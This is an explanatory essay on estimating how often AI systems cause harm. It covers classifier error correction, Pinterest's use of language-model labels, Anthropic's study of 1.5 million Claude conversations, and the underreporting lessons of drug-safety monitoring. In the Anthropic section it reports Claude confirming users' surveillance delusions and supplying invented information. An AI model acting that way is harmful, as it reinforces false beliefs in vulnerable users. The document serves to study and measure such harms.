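*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly automated method used by Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Pinterest has measured prevalence daily for over a year using a language model to label content, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Before launching a measurement, the company checks the model's labels against the majority vote of three human labels. It then keeps sending a random portion of the sample to human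 reviewers to check whether the model's accuracy has drifted.

Pinterest also samples more heavily from content that its safety models score as risky, and weights the results to compensate. Suppose it sampled 1 in 10 risky-looking views and 1 in 1,000 of the others. A violation among the risky-looking views would count as 10 and a violation elsewhere as 1,000. The estimate stays unbiased, and in production the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations. If the weights are too extreme, however, one unexpected violation in the lightly sampled group can greatly change the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the 95% range was almost three times as wide with very aggressive weighting as with moderate weighting.

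### Correcting the flagged share

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of truly harmful cases that a classifier flags, so low sensitivity means missed harms. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, so low specificity means false alarms. The flagged share contains both correct and false flags:

**flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)**

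*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true prevalence:

**true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a sample of 10 million conversations, it produces these results:

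| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 900 out of 10,899, or about 8%. The other 92% are false positives, even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of all conversations correctly. The flagged share is 0.109%, about eleven times the true prevalence. The formula corrects for this and recovers the true prevalence: (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

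This works only because the example gives the exact sensitivity and specificity. A company has to estimate them, and a small error in the specificity is enough to ruin the result. In the next table, the company always assumes a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, but the real values vary.

| Real sensitivity | Real specificity | Flags | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 10,899 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
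| 90% | 99.89% | 11,899 | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 99.91% | 9,899 | below zero |
| 80% | 99.9% | 10,799 | 0.9 in 10,000 |

If the specificity is really 99.89%, the classifier raises one more false alarm per 10,000 harmless conversations, and the corrected estimate roughly doubles. An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity, which is a thousand times larger, changes the estimate by only about a tenth. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so a tiny change in specificity affects the estimate more than a big change in sensitivity.

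Pinterest therefore tunes its labeller mainly to avoid false alarms. Its staff also distrust any sudden rise in prevalence until they have rechecked it, since labelling errors in rare categories mostly push the figure up. The company normally shows the flagged share uncorrected on its internal dashboards, but applies the formula once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, a ratio that is over nine-tenths in the example above.

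### How many human labels it takes

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of a corrected estimate:

**variance ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²**

F is the share of n conversations that the classifier flagged, P is the corrected prevalence, and Se and Sp are the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. To estimate Se and Sp, people labelled m₀ conversations as harmless and m₁ as harmful. The 95% range is P plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

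In the example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the middle term, the one for specificity. Even if people labelled 400,000 harmless conversations, the range would run from zero to about 2.1 in 10,000. If they instead labelled 400,000 random conversations and ignored the classifier, they would find about 40 harmful ones, for a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000. For a harm this rare, using the classifier and the formula in this way gives a less precise estimate than labelling a random sample without a classifier.

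It is much better to have people read the flagged conversations. Flagged share times precision is the share of all conversations that are both flagged and harmful, which gives another route to the same answer:

**true prevalence = flagged share × precision ÷ sensitivity**

If people read 1,000 of the 10,899 flagged conversations, they will find about 83 harmful ones. The estimate then has a range of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000, provided the company knows the sensitivity. But precision changes whenever the prevalence does, so people have to read a new batch for every reporting period, though the company can in principle reuse its figures for sensitivity and specificity.

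Sensitivity remains hard to measure, because only about 1 in 100,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case, and reading a random sample will find few of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions with customers. The checker caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present, and in one case it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. As a rough illustration, it estimates that if a checker this weak flags 10% of cases, 29–56% could be faulty.

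Companies can usually reduce the number of harmful events a classifier misses by lowering the threshold at which it raises a flag, but this increases false alarms; raising the threshold does the opposite. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its October 2025 prevalence figures: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compared this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A low threshold makes sense for a system that offers help to people in crisis, but it is acceptable for measurement only if the company then removes the false alarms from the count.

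In its announcement, OpenAI did not report the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, or say whether it corrected the prevalence figures for classifier errors. This matters for a figure as small as the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, because false positives alone would produce that figure if the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages. OpenAI did warn that small differences in measurement could significantly change the numbers it reports.

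Error rates measured on one model's conversations may be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with language models that graded two smaller models' answers to exam-style questions. Each judge's score was sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On the biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The correction formula divides by the judge's score, so mismatched error rates distort the result more when the judge is weaker. A harm classifier could fail similarly if a company measured its error rates on an old model and the new one phrased its bad advice more tactfully.

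### When the experts disagree

The correction treats human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on 71–77% of the responses they rated, so such a rule could decide the labels for the other 23–29%.

Suppose two clinicians rate the same 1,000 responses. They both call 150 bad and 600 acceptable, and they disagree on the other 250, so they agree 75% of the time. The failure rate is 15% if both clinicians must call a response bad for it to count, and 40% if only one must. The gap between these two rates always equals the share of responses on which the raters disagree. At OpenAI's agreement levels of 71% to 77%, the gap would be 23 to 29 percentage points.

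A majority vote produces a single number, but a different panel might have produced another. If each of the 250 splits has a right answer, one of the two clinicians was wrong each time, so at least 250 of their 2,000 labels (12.5%) are mistakes. Labels with this many errors can't establish that a classifier has a specificity of 99.9%.

OpenAI's clinicians were rating responses to difficult conversations. People would agree far more often on ordinary traffic, but they could still disagree about which conversations are harmful. If two raters each flag 5 conversations in 10,000 with no overlap, they agree on 99.9% of the traffic even though they disagree on every conversation that either of them flagged. A useful agreement figure therefore has to be calculated from the conversations that at least one rater flagged.

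### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues that followed most of the six steps. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort what users believe, how they judge right and wrong, or what they do. They call this "disempowerment potential" and rate it as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates for the severe rating below are rounded figures from Anthropic's summary.

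| Type | What a severe case looks like | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. In one group of severe reality distortions, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In a group of severe action distortions, users asked Claude to write nearly every message to a romantic interest and sent them with few changes.

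The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from consumer use of Claude.ai between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each on the three types of distortion and on four conditions that might make distortion worse, such as the user's vulnerability. For privacy, no one at Anthropic read the raw conversations in this sample.

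Screening out irrelevant conversations reduces false alarms. Severe reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of all conversations but about 1 in 100 of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly gave the severe label to 0.1% of the conversations it rated, about 110 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases would be false alarms. If it did so for 1%, nearly all of them would be.

Anthropic's checks don't show which of these possibilities is correct. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, making 350 labels. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. That is respectable agreement on a four-point scale, but even if Opus had made no errors on the 50 conversations, its false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%. Errors of one level could also inflate the count of severe cases. The sample contained about 6,000 moderate cases of reality distortion, and if Opus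 had labelled just 500 moderate cases as severe, over two-fifths of the severe count would be wrong.

The screening step causes an error in the other direction. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues don't correct their rates for these errors. Their 95% ranges reflect only random sampling error, and the range for severe reality distortion is about 0.072–0.080%. They warn readers not to treat the figures as high-precision estimates, and 1 in 1,300 is best read as "somewhere around 1 in 1,000".

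#### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or does afterwards. They asked whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's judgment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor behaves impeccably. Two of the three types also depend heavily on the user's behaviour, because the user has to hand over judgments or decisions. Counting the severe cases therefore wouldn't give the rate of bad responses by Claude.

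Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, for action distortion in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice often don't come back to report it or never realise it was bad. That is plausible, but they had tested the classifier on only a handful of genuine examples of these signs, so false alarms might offset some of the missing cases.

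#### Differences by topic

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type. The figure was about 5% for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of conversations. This is the dilution described earlier, in real data. (The 8% can't be set against the 1 in 1,300, because it includes moderate cases.)

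#### The rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They classified more than 500,000 of these, dating from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

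People who press a feedback button differ from typical users. The screening model kept about 22% of the feedback conversations in its test but only 7% of ordinary ones, so feedback conversations are about three times as likely to touch on the relevant subjects. A change in who gives feedback, or why, could change the measured rate of harm even if the true rate stayed the same. Suppose that in one month users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 40 are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple failures such as broken code. If a better model then halves the complaints, the 40 disempowering conversations make up 5.3% of the feedback instead of 4%, although their number hasn't changed.

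Users also gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to other conversations. If satisfied users became more likely to give a thumbs up, that would also raise the share.

The rate rose within the riskiest topics as well as overall, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is also a weaker explanation. The increase began at about that time but built up over several months, and a more harmful model would probably have caused a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues don't choose between the remaining possibilities, which include users growing more comfortable confiding in Claude. Repeating the December measurement each year on ordinary conversations would be a far better test.

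### Conversations missing from the sample

The December sample covers only consumer use of Claude.ai, so it leaves out enterprise accounts and other companies' products that run Claude through the API. The rate of reality distortion might be much higher in a companion app that runs on the API than on Claude.ai, and much lower in an accounting tool. Sharma and colleagues also expect rates to differ between AI companies, because both the models and the people who choose them differ. They nevertheless calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This figure gives a fair sense of scale, but only if the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users.

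Temporary chats, which don't stay in a user's history, are also likely to be missing from the sample. People may use them for subjects they don't want on record. If 5% of conversations were temporary and these were four times as likely to be harmful as other conversations, a sample without them would understate the overall harm rate by 13%. If they were twenty times as likely, the sample would understate it by almost half.

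Sampling single conversations also misses harm that builds up across many of them. Sampling users and reading all their conversations over a month would catch this, but it would intrude more on their privacy.

A company could run its classifier at the end of each temporary chat, record whether the chat was flagged, and then delete the text. It would then know what share of these chats were flagged, but nobody could read the flagged ones to find out how many were harmful.

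## How many harms go unreported

A company's classifiers can't detect harms that happen after a conversation ends. If a person follows a chatbot's advice to stop taking a medicine and has a seizure a week later, the seizure is counted only if someone reports it. That requires five steps in a row. This table shows how many of 1,000 hypothetical harms get through each step.

| Step | Share that pass | Harms left |
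|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 50% | 500 |
| They suspect the AI system | 40% | 200 |
| They know where to report it | 30% | 60 |
| They bother to report it | 50% | 30 |
| The recipient accepts the report and records it | 80% | 24 |

The reporting probability is the product of the five shares: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.024. Together, the five steps lose 97.6% of harms, although no single step loses more than 70% of those that reach it. A publicity campaign that doubled the share of people who know where to report would double the records from 24 to 48, while accepting every report at the last step would add only six.

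Drug-safety researchers have asked patients why they don't report harmful reactions. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of patients. In ten, patients didn't recognise the reaction, didn't know they could report it or didn't know how. In six, they believed that only safe drugs reach the market, or that doctors already know about any serious reaction. Other patients found reporting too much work, left it to their doctor, or complained that the authorities never responded to reports. Three studies found that better-educated patients were more likely to report. If chatbot users behave similarly, complaint counts will understate a model's harm to less-educated people.

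In a survey of doctors cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022), about 76% gave as a reason for not reporting a reaction that it was already well known, 71% that it was trivial, and 66% that they weren't sure the drug had caused it. Leaving out well-known reactions is sensible if the purpose of reporting is to discover new side effects, but it makes reports a very poor way to count harms, because doctors report a smaller share of cases as a harm becomes better known.

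### Measured losses in medicine

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, provides the standard estimate of how many drug reactions go unreported. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found were missing from the official reporting system. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. A system at the low end of that range received reports of 18 reactions in 100, nine times as many as the 2 in 100 reported at the high end.

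Even serious adverse drug reactions usually went unreported. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% for serious reactions.

In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004) made such an estimate for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, usually to a medicine, that doctors can hardly overlook. They counted 25 reports of it to Canada's national monitoring programme from 1995 to 2000. They then asked 22 burn centres for their cases, and 14 reported a total of 250 admissions. Hospital discharge records contained 4,349 cases under a diagnostic code that also covers milder conditions, and the researchers estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis. The 25 reports therefore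 amounted to 10% of the burn-centre admissions, or just under 4% of the estimated hospital total.

The 4% estimate assumes that the 15.5% share is right. If the share were 10%, there would have been about 435 cases, and the programme would have received reports of nearly 6% of them. Even then, about 94% would have gone unreported, which is a very large share for a reaction this severe.

Researchers have three main ways of getting the "true" count in studies like these:

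- They can search intensively, by examining patients or reading every record in a hospital for a limited period. Hazell and Shakir's 94% is a share of the reactions found in this way.
- They can use records that somebody keeps for another purpose, such as the Canadian discharge records.
- They can measure the harm rate in a group they follow closely and multiply it by national use.

*Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* (2008) used the third method for statins, which lower cholesterol and in rare cases cause severe muscle breakdown. The study multiplied the rate of hospital admissions for this condition among a known population of statin users by estimated statin use across the United States, then compared the result with the number of reports the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received. The FDA had received reports of about 5% of the cases linked to atorvastatin, 14% for simvastatin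 and 31% for cerivastatin.

None of these methods gives a perfect count. Even an intensive search misses reactions that nobody recognises, so more go unreported than it estimates. A rate from one group may also be wrong for the rest of the country. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) estimated reporting rates above 100% for some pairs of drug and reaction. That is impossible, so either the expected number of reactions was too low or the FDA's records included reactions that the drug hadn't caused.

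### Why one multiplier won't do

The measured share of harms that go unreported varies too much to correct every count of reports with the same multiplier. If 94% went unreported, for example, the multiplier would be about 17. The vaccine figures below come from *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), which divided the rate of reports to this American system by the rate in studies of a monitored population. Anaphylaxis is a sudden, severe allergic reaction.

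| Harm | Share reported | Harms implied by 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 3.7% | about 2,700 |
| Muscle breakdown, atorvastatin | 5.0% | 2,000 |
| Anaphylaxis, ordinary flu vaccine | 13% | about 770 |
| Muscle breakdown, cerivastatin | 31.2% | about 320 |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic flu vaccine | 76% | about 130 |

Multiplying by 17 would turn 100 reports of anaphylaxis after the pandemic vaccine into an estimate of 1,700 cases, when there were actually about 130. Two statins with 100 reports each would look equally dangerous, although one had caused six times as many injuries as the other. The difference between the two flu vaccines is the hardest to reconcile with a single multiplier, because the reaction and the reporting system are the same for both. Doctors and the public were presumably watching the pandemic vaccine much more closely.

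The share of harms that gets reported also depends on the country. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* gives reporting rates for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after the AstraZeneca vaccine that ranged from 0.93 per million doses in one country to 11.59 in another. Chance may account for some of that difference because the syndrome is so rare, but the same vaccine is unlikely to cause it twelve times as often in one country as in another.

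Harms from AI vary at least as much as these. A death after months of conversations with a chatbot may lead to a lawsuit and a newspaper investigation, while hardly anyone reports a wrong answer that wastes an afternoon of their time. Each kind of harm needs its own estimate of the reporting probability, measured in the same place and period as the reports.

### What the incident databases collect

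The AI Incident Database, a public archive, depends on published reports, mostly news stories, which human editors group into incidents. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor indexes similar public reports by a different method, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. Most harms can reach either archive only if a journalist hears about them and thinks they are worth a story.

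*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that the AI Incident Database contains too few minor events and too many high-profile ones. Novelty probably affects news coverage too. The first lawyer to submit court cases invented by a chatbot makes headlines, but the five-hundredth may not, so this kind of harm could become more common while the number of new entries fell.

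An entry isn't necessarily one harm, either. The database includes near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. This could count as one incident or thousands, and Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, describe a tension between the two. They face the same difficulty with popular chatbots, where even an unlikely error can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. They have proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident. A harm rate that uses the number of entries as its numerator therefore depends partly on these editorial decisions.

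### A test against California's crash reports

Testing how well news-based records track changes in a harm over time requires a better record to compare them with. One exists for self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used the compulsory collision reports as their best approximation of the truth and checked whether the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars rose and fell with them.

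The comparison ran from January 2019 to February 2025. In any one month, the database had at most 4 incidents and California at most 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Slow reporting didn't explain the mismatch, since shifting one series against the other by up to six months never raised the correlation above 0.199 or made it statistically significant.

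They then gave each month in each series one of six labels, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The labels depend on how high the count is compared with its average and whether it is rising. The two series had the same label in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the two achieved:

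**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so the database barely matched the compulsory reports. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision every month.

The exact figure may not be reliable. The paper gives the comparison's length as 85 months, but its dates span only 74. The database also includes Tesla crashes and a few incidents outside California, and the paper describes excluding them only for a later exercise. If they were still in the main comparison, some of the disagreement arose because the two series covered different cars. With at most four incidents a month, one more or one fewer news story could change a month's label.

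In the later exercise, Abraham and colleagues read the entries instead of counting them. They picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and the crash that led Cruise to withdraw in 2023, and argued that experts could learn a lot by reading the database this way. Experts probably could, but people who already know an industry's history will easily find its turning points. The researchers acknowledge that these events also mark changes in how many cars were on the road rather than how dangerous each car was.

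Self-driving car crashes should be easy to record in a news archive, because they happen in public and anyone can see which car was involved. Many of the harms linked to chatbots happen in private and have several possible causes. Archive counts may well track those harms even less closely, but nobody can run the same test for chatbots without something like California's compulsory reports.

### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

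Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists apply the same method to lists of patients.

Imagine that a regulator has a list of 60 people who were injured after following a chatbot's advice, and that a hospital network has a separate list of 40. Twelve people are on both. The regulator's list therefore contains 12 of the hospitals' 40 cases, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all cases, and 60 cases are 30% of the total, the total is 200:

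**total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200**

The two lists together name 88 different people, so the estimate implies another 112 who are on neither. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the 12 matches. Nine matches would have given 267, and sixteen would have given 150. Mistakes in matching have the same effect. If three of the people on both lists appear under a false name on one of them, and the regulator fails to match them, it will estimate 267 instead of 200.

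The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Two lists that draw on the news break this assumption badly. Suppose there were 200 injuries, but journalists wrote about only 50. One archive picks up 40 of those 50, another picks up 30, and 24 are in both. The formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, which is the number of injuries in the news. The other 150 had no chance of entering either archive, so the formula misses them. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would have much the same problem, and at best would show how many harms the press has covered.

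Lists from separate sources can still give too low a total if severe cases are more likely to appear on both. Suppose there are 100 severe harms and 900 mild ones, and two lists each contain half of the severe harms and 2% of the mild ones. Each list has 68 cases, and about 25 are on both, so the formula gives a total of about 180, although there are 1,000 harms. Estimating severe and mild harms separately would fix this in principle, but the two lists would share less than one mild case on average, and the formula can't give an estimate when there are no matches.

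The estimate will instead be too high if a company settles complaints on condition that the victims don't talk to journalists, because too few cases will then appear in both its complaints and the news.

Calls to a poison centre and complaints to a chatbot company would be a better pair of lists than two news archives, provided the centre asked callers where they had got their advice. Public forums are another possible source. Chen, Faviez and colleagues (2018), in *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*, searched 21 million posts on French patient forums and found 3,443 about methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders. Their software detected 61 adverse reactions in those posts, but experts who checked its work found it only moderately accurate. People who post about a bad experience may also be more likely to complain to the company, in which case the two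 lists wouldn't be fully independent. The numbers from two lists can't show whether the lists are independent, but a third list would allow some checks.

### Publicity, lawsuits and new ways to report

An unknown reporting probability distorts a trend little if it stays the same, but it often changes. In the statin study, the FDA received reports of an estimated 14.8% of cases of muscle breakdown before doctors received a warning letter about cerivastatin, and 35.0% afterwards. If the number of injuries had stayed the same, reports would still have risen to 2.4 times their previous level.

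Official attention doesn't always increase reporting so quickly. The European Union keeps a list of medicines under additional monitoring, partly to encourage reports. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) examined reports on 11 medicines for a year before and a year after they joined the list. They found a gradual rise but no immediate jump for any of the medicines. They counted reports without dividing by use, so growing sales could have contributed to the rise.

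Publicity about AI harms can also generate more publicity. In 2026 the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, published a blog post stating that fraud using deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people) had become "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran an article whose headline described the post as a study. That coverage might prompt more victims to come forward and more journalists to write about them.

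Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effect of publicity from the database's 296 deepfake incidents by adjusting for the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They also adjusted for the spread of the tools, using the stars that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After both adjustments, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and it stayed high for the next 43 months. The result held under several changes to their assumptions, but neither adjustment is very convincing. GitHub stars are a poor measure of how often criminals use a tool. People also search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more harm, so adjusting for searches may remove part of the real increase in risk.

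Lawsuits add reports automatically, because an American drug company has to treat every complaint served on it as an adverse event and send it to the FDA, according to Drug and Device Law Blog's *Adverse event reporting by numbers* (2008). The blog is critical of the lawyers who bring such cases, but its point about the count holds whoever is right in court. If 2,000 people sue in one year over injuries from the previous ten years, the FDA receives 2,000 reports that year.

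Sorting reports by the date of the injury solves this but makes the latest months look safer than they were, because many reports about them haven't arrived yet. The average reporting delay for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database was 170 days. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by "nowcasting". For example, if 60% of reports usually arrive within six months, and 30 reports have arrived about harms from six months ago, the eventual total should be about 50. The correction fails if people start reporting faster than they used to, as they may after a scandal.

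A new reporting button in a chatbot would remove two of the steps, since users would know where to report and could do so easily. Complaints might quickly triple. The company could measure this effect by first giving the button to a random half of its users. Both halves would use the same model in the same weeks, so if users with the button sent 900 reports and those without it sent 300, the button would have tripled the reporting probability. The company could then divide later counts by three when comparing them with earlier ones. This wouldn't reveal how many harms go unreported in either half, and the factor of three might shrink once the button was no longer new.

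New legal duties can have a similar effect. In Germany, reports about medicines for attention disorders rose between 2017 and 2018. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes this mainly to European legislation that required drug companies to pass on reports of non-serious reactions. Most of the extra reports were non-serious, and many came from consumers. Regulators who count serious and non-serious reports separately can therefore attribute some of the rise to the new rules. They will need to do the same for AI when new duties to report incidents take effect.

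### The months after a launch

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that the number of British reports about seven anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. Many textbooks and papers now treat this "Weber effect" as a general rule. If it held for AI, where companies constantly replace old models with new ones, a model in its second year might seem to be getting safer just because people were reporting fewer of its faults.

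The evidence for a general rule is weak. A later study found the effect for anti-inflammatory drugs in the United States, but studies of antidepressants and blood-pressure drugs had mixed results. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about nine months and then stayed roughly level. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test showed a significant decline after the second year. Weber's drugs may have been unusual because British doctors at the time were told to watch new medicines especially closely for two years. Weber also found that only reports of mild reactions fell, while reports of serious ones held steady, a detail that people who cite the effect often leave out.

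Four of the five researchers on that study worked for a drug-safety data company, which had an interest in showing that the FDA's data were reliable. A bigger problem is that the study had no figures on how many patients used the drugs, so the number of reports could have stayed level while reports per patient fell.

To deal with this, Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, divided reports by estimated sales for seven cancer drugs. They had to estimate sales by dividing revenue by price, so the rates are rough. None of the drugs followed Weber's pattern, but reports per unit sold fell in the second year for five of the seven, and for one they kept falling through all five years. That looks like a different launch effect, in which reporting is highest at the start. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* found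 a peak at the end of the second year for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, but not for the other two.

A company therefore can't correct its complaint counts with a standard launch curve, but it can compare a new model's first three months with the old model's first three months instead of its last three. This is fairer as long as nothing else about reporting has changed. If the new model launched with a reporting button or during a scandal, its complaints will rise for reasons unrelated to its age.

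## What drug-safety monitoring does when the denominator is missing

Drug regulators receive millions of reports of harm a year. They can't calculate a harm rate from these reports because they know only roughly how many people took each medicine and don't know what share of reactions are reported. To decide which medicines to investigate, they compare the reports about one medicine with the reports about others, or divide the number of reports by a rough measure of use, such as prescriptions. When a question is serious enough, they follow a known group of patients and count the harms themselves.

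### Reports that people choose to send

Spontaneous reporting systems collect the reports that doctors, patients and others choose to send in. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs one called the Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* invites reports from professionals and the public, and requires only a suspicion that the medicine caused the reaction. For established medicines, the agency asks for reports of all serious suspected reactions. For medicines under additional monitoring, which carry a black triangle on the leaflet, it asks for reports of every suspected reaction, however mild. Two medicines with identical side effects will therefore tend to produce different numbers of reports if only one has a triangle.

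The number of reports also changes with the habits of the people who send them. Reports from British health professionals doubled between 2009 and 2017 and then fell in 2018, according to the MHRA's *Yellow Card*. The agency responded by asking doctors and pharmacists to report more, rather than taking the fall as a sign that medicines had become safer.

In the United States, drug companies must report suspected reactions to the FDA, while patients and most doctors do so voluntarily. These reports used to go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 the FDA began replacing it and six other databases, which together handled about 6 million reports a year, with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The new system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), it doesn't change what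 companies have to submit. The public therefore sees reports sooner but still lacks the denominators needed to calculate harm rates.

The FDA's page on AEMS warns that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence" of the events they describe. Some reports are duplicates or incomplete, nobody has verified the information, and the patient's disease or another drug may have caused the reaction. Even without these faults, the number of reports would be exposure × harm rate × reporting probability, and the database contains neither the exposure nor the reporting probability. Visitors to the public dashboard must also acknowledge a warning, quoted in the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, that the data alone can't show how rates change over time or how products compare. Two of the reasons, according to an older set of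 FDA slides, are that publicity and a product's time on the market both influence reporting.

The reports are useful for revealing harms that nobody was looking for. In guidance for its safety reviewers, the FDA (2024) describes how they read individual reports for clues about cause. They check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and came back when the patient started again. One well-documented case in which the reaction came back can be enough to establish that the drug was responsible, even without a denominator.

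### Comparing reports with other reports

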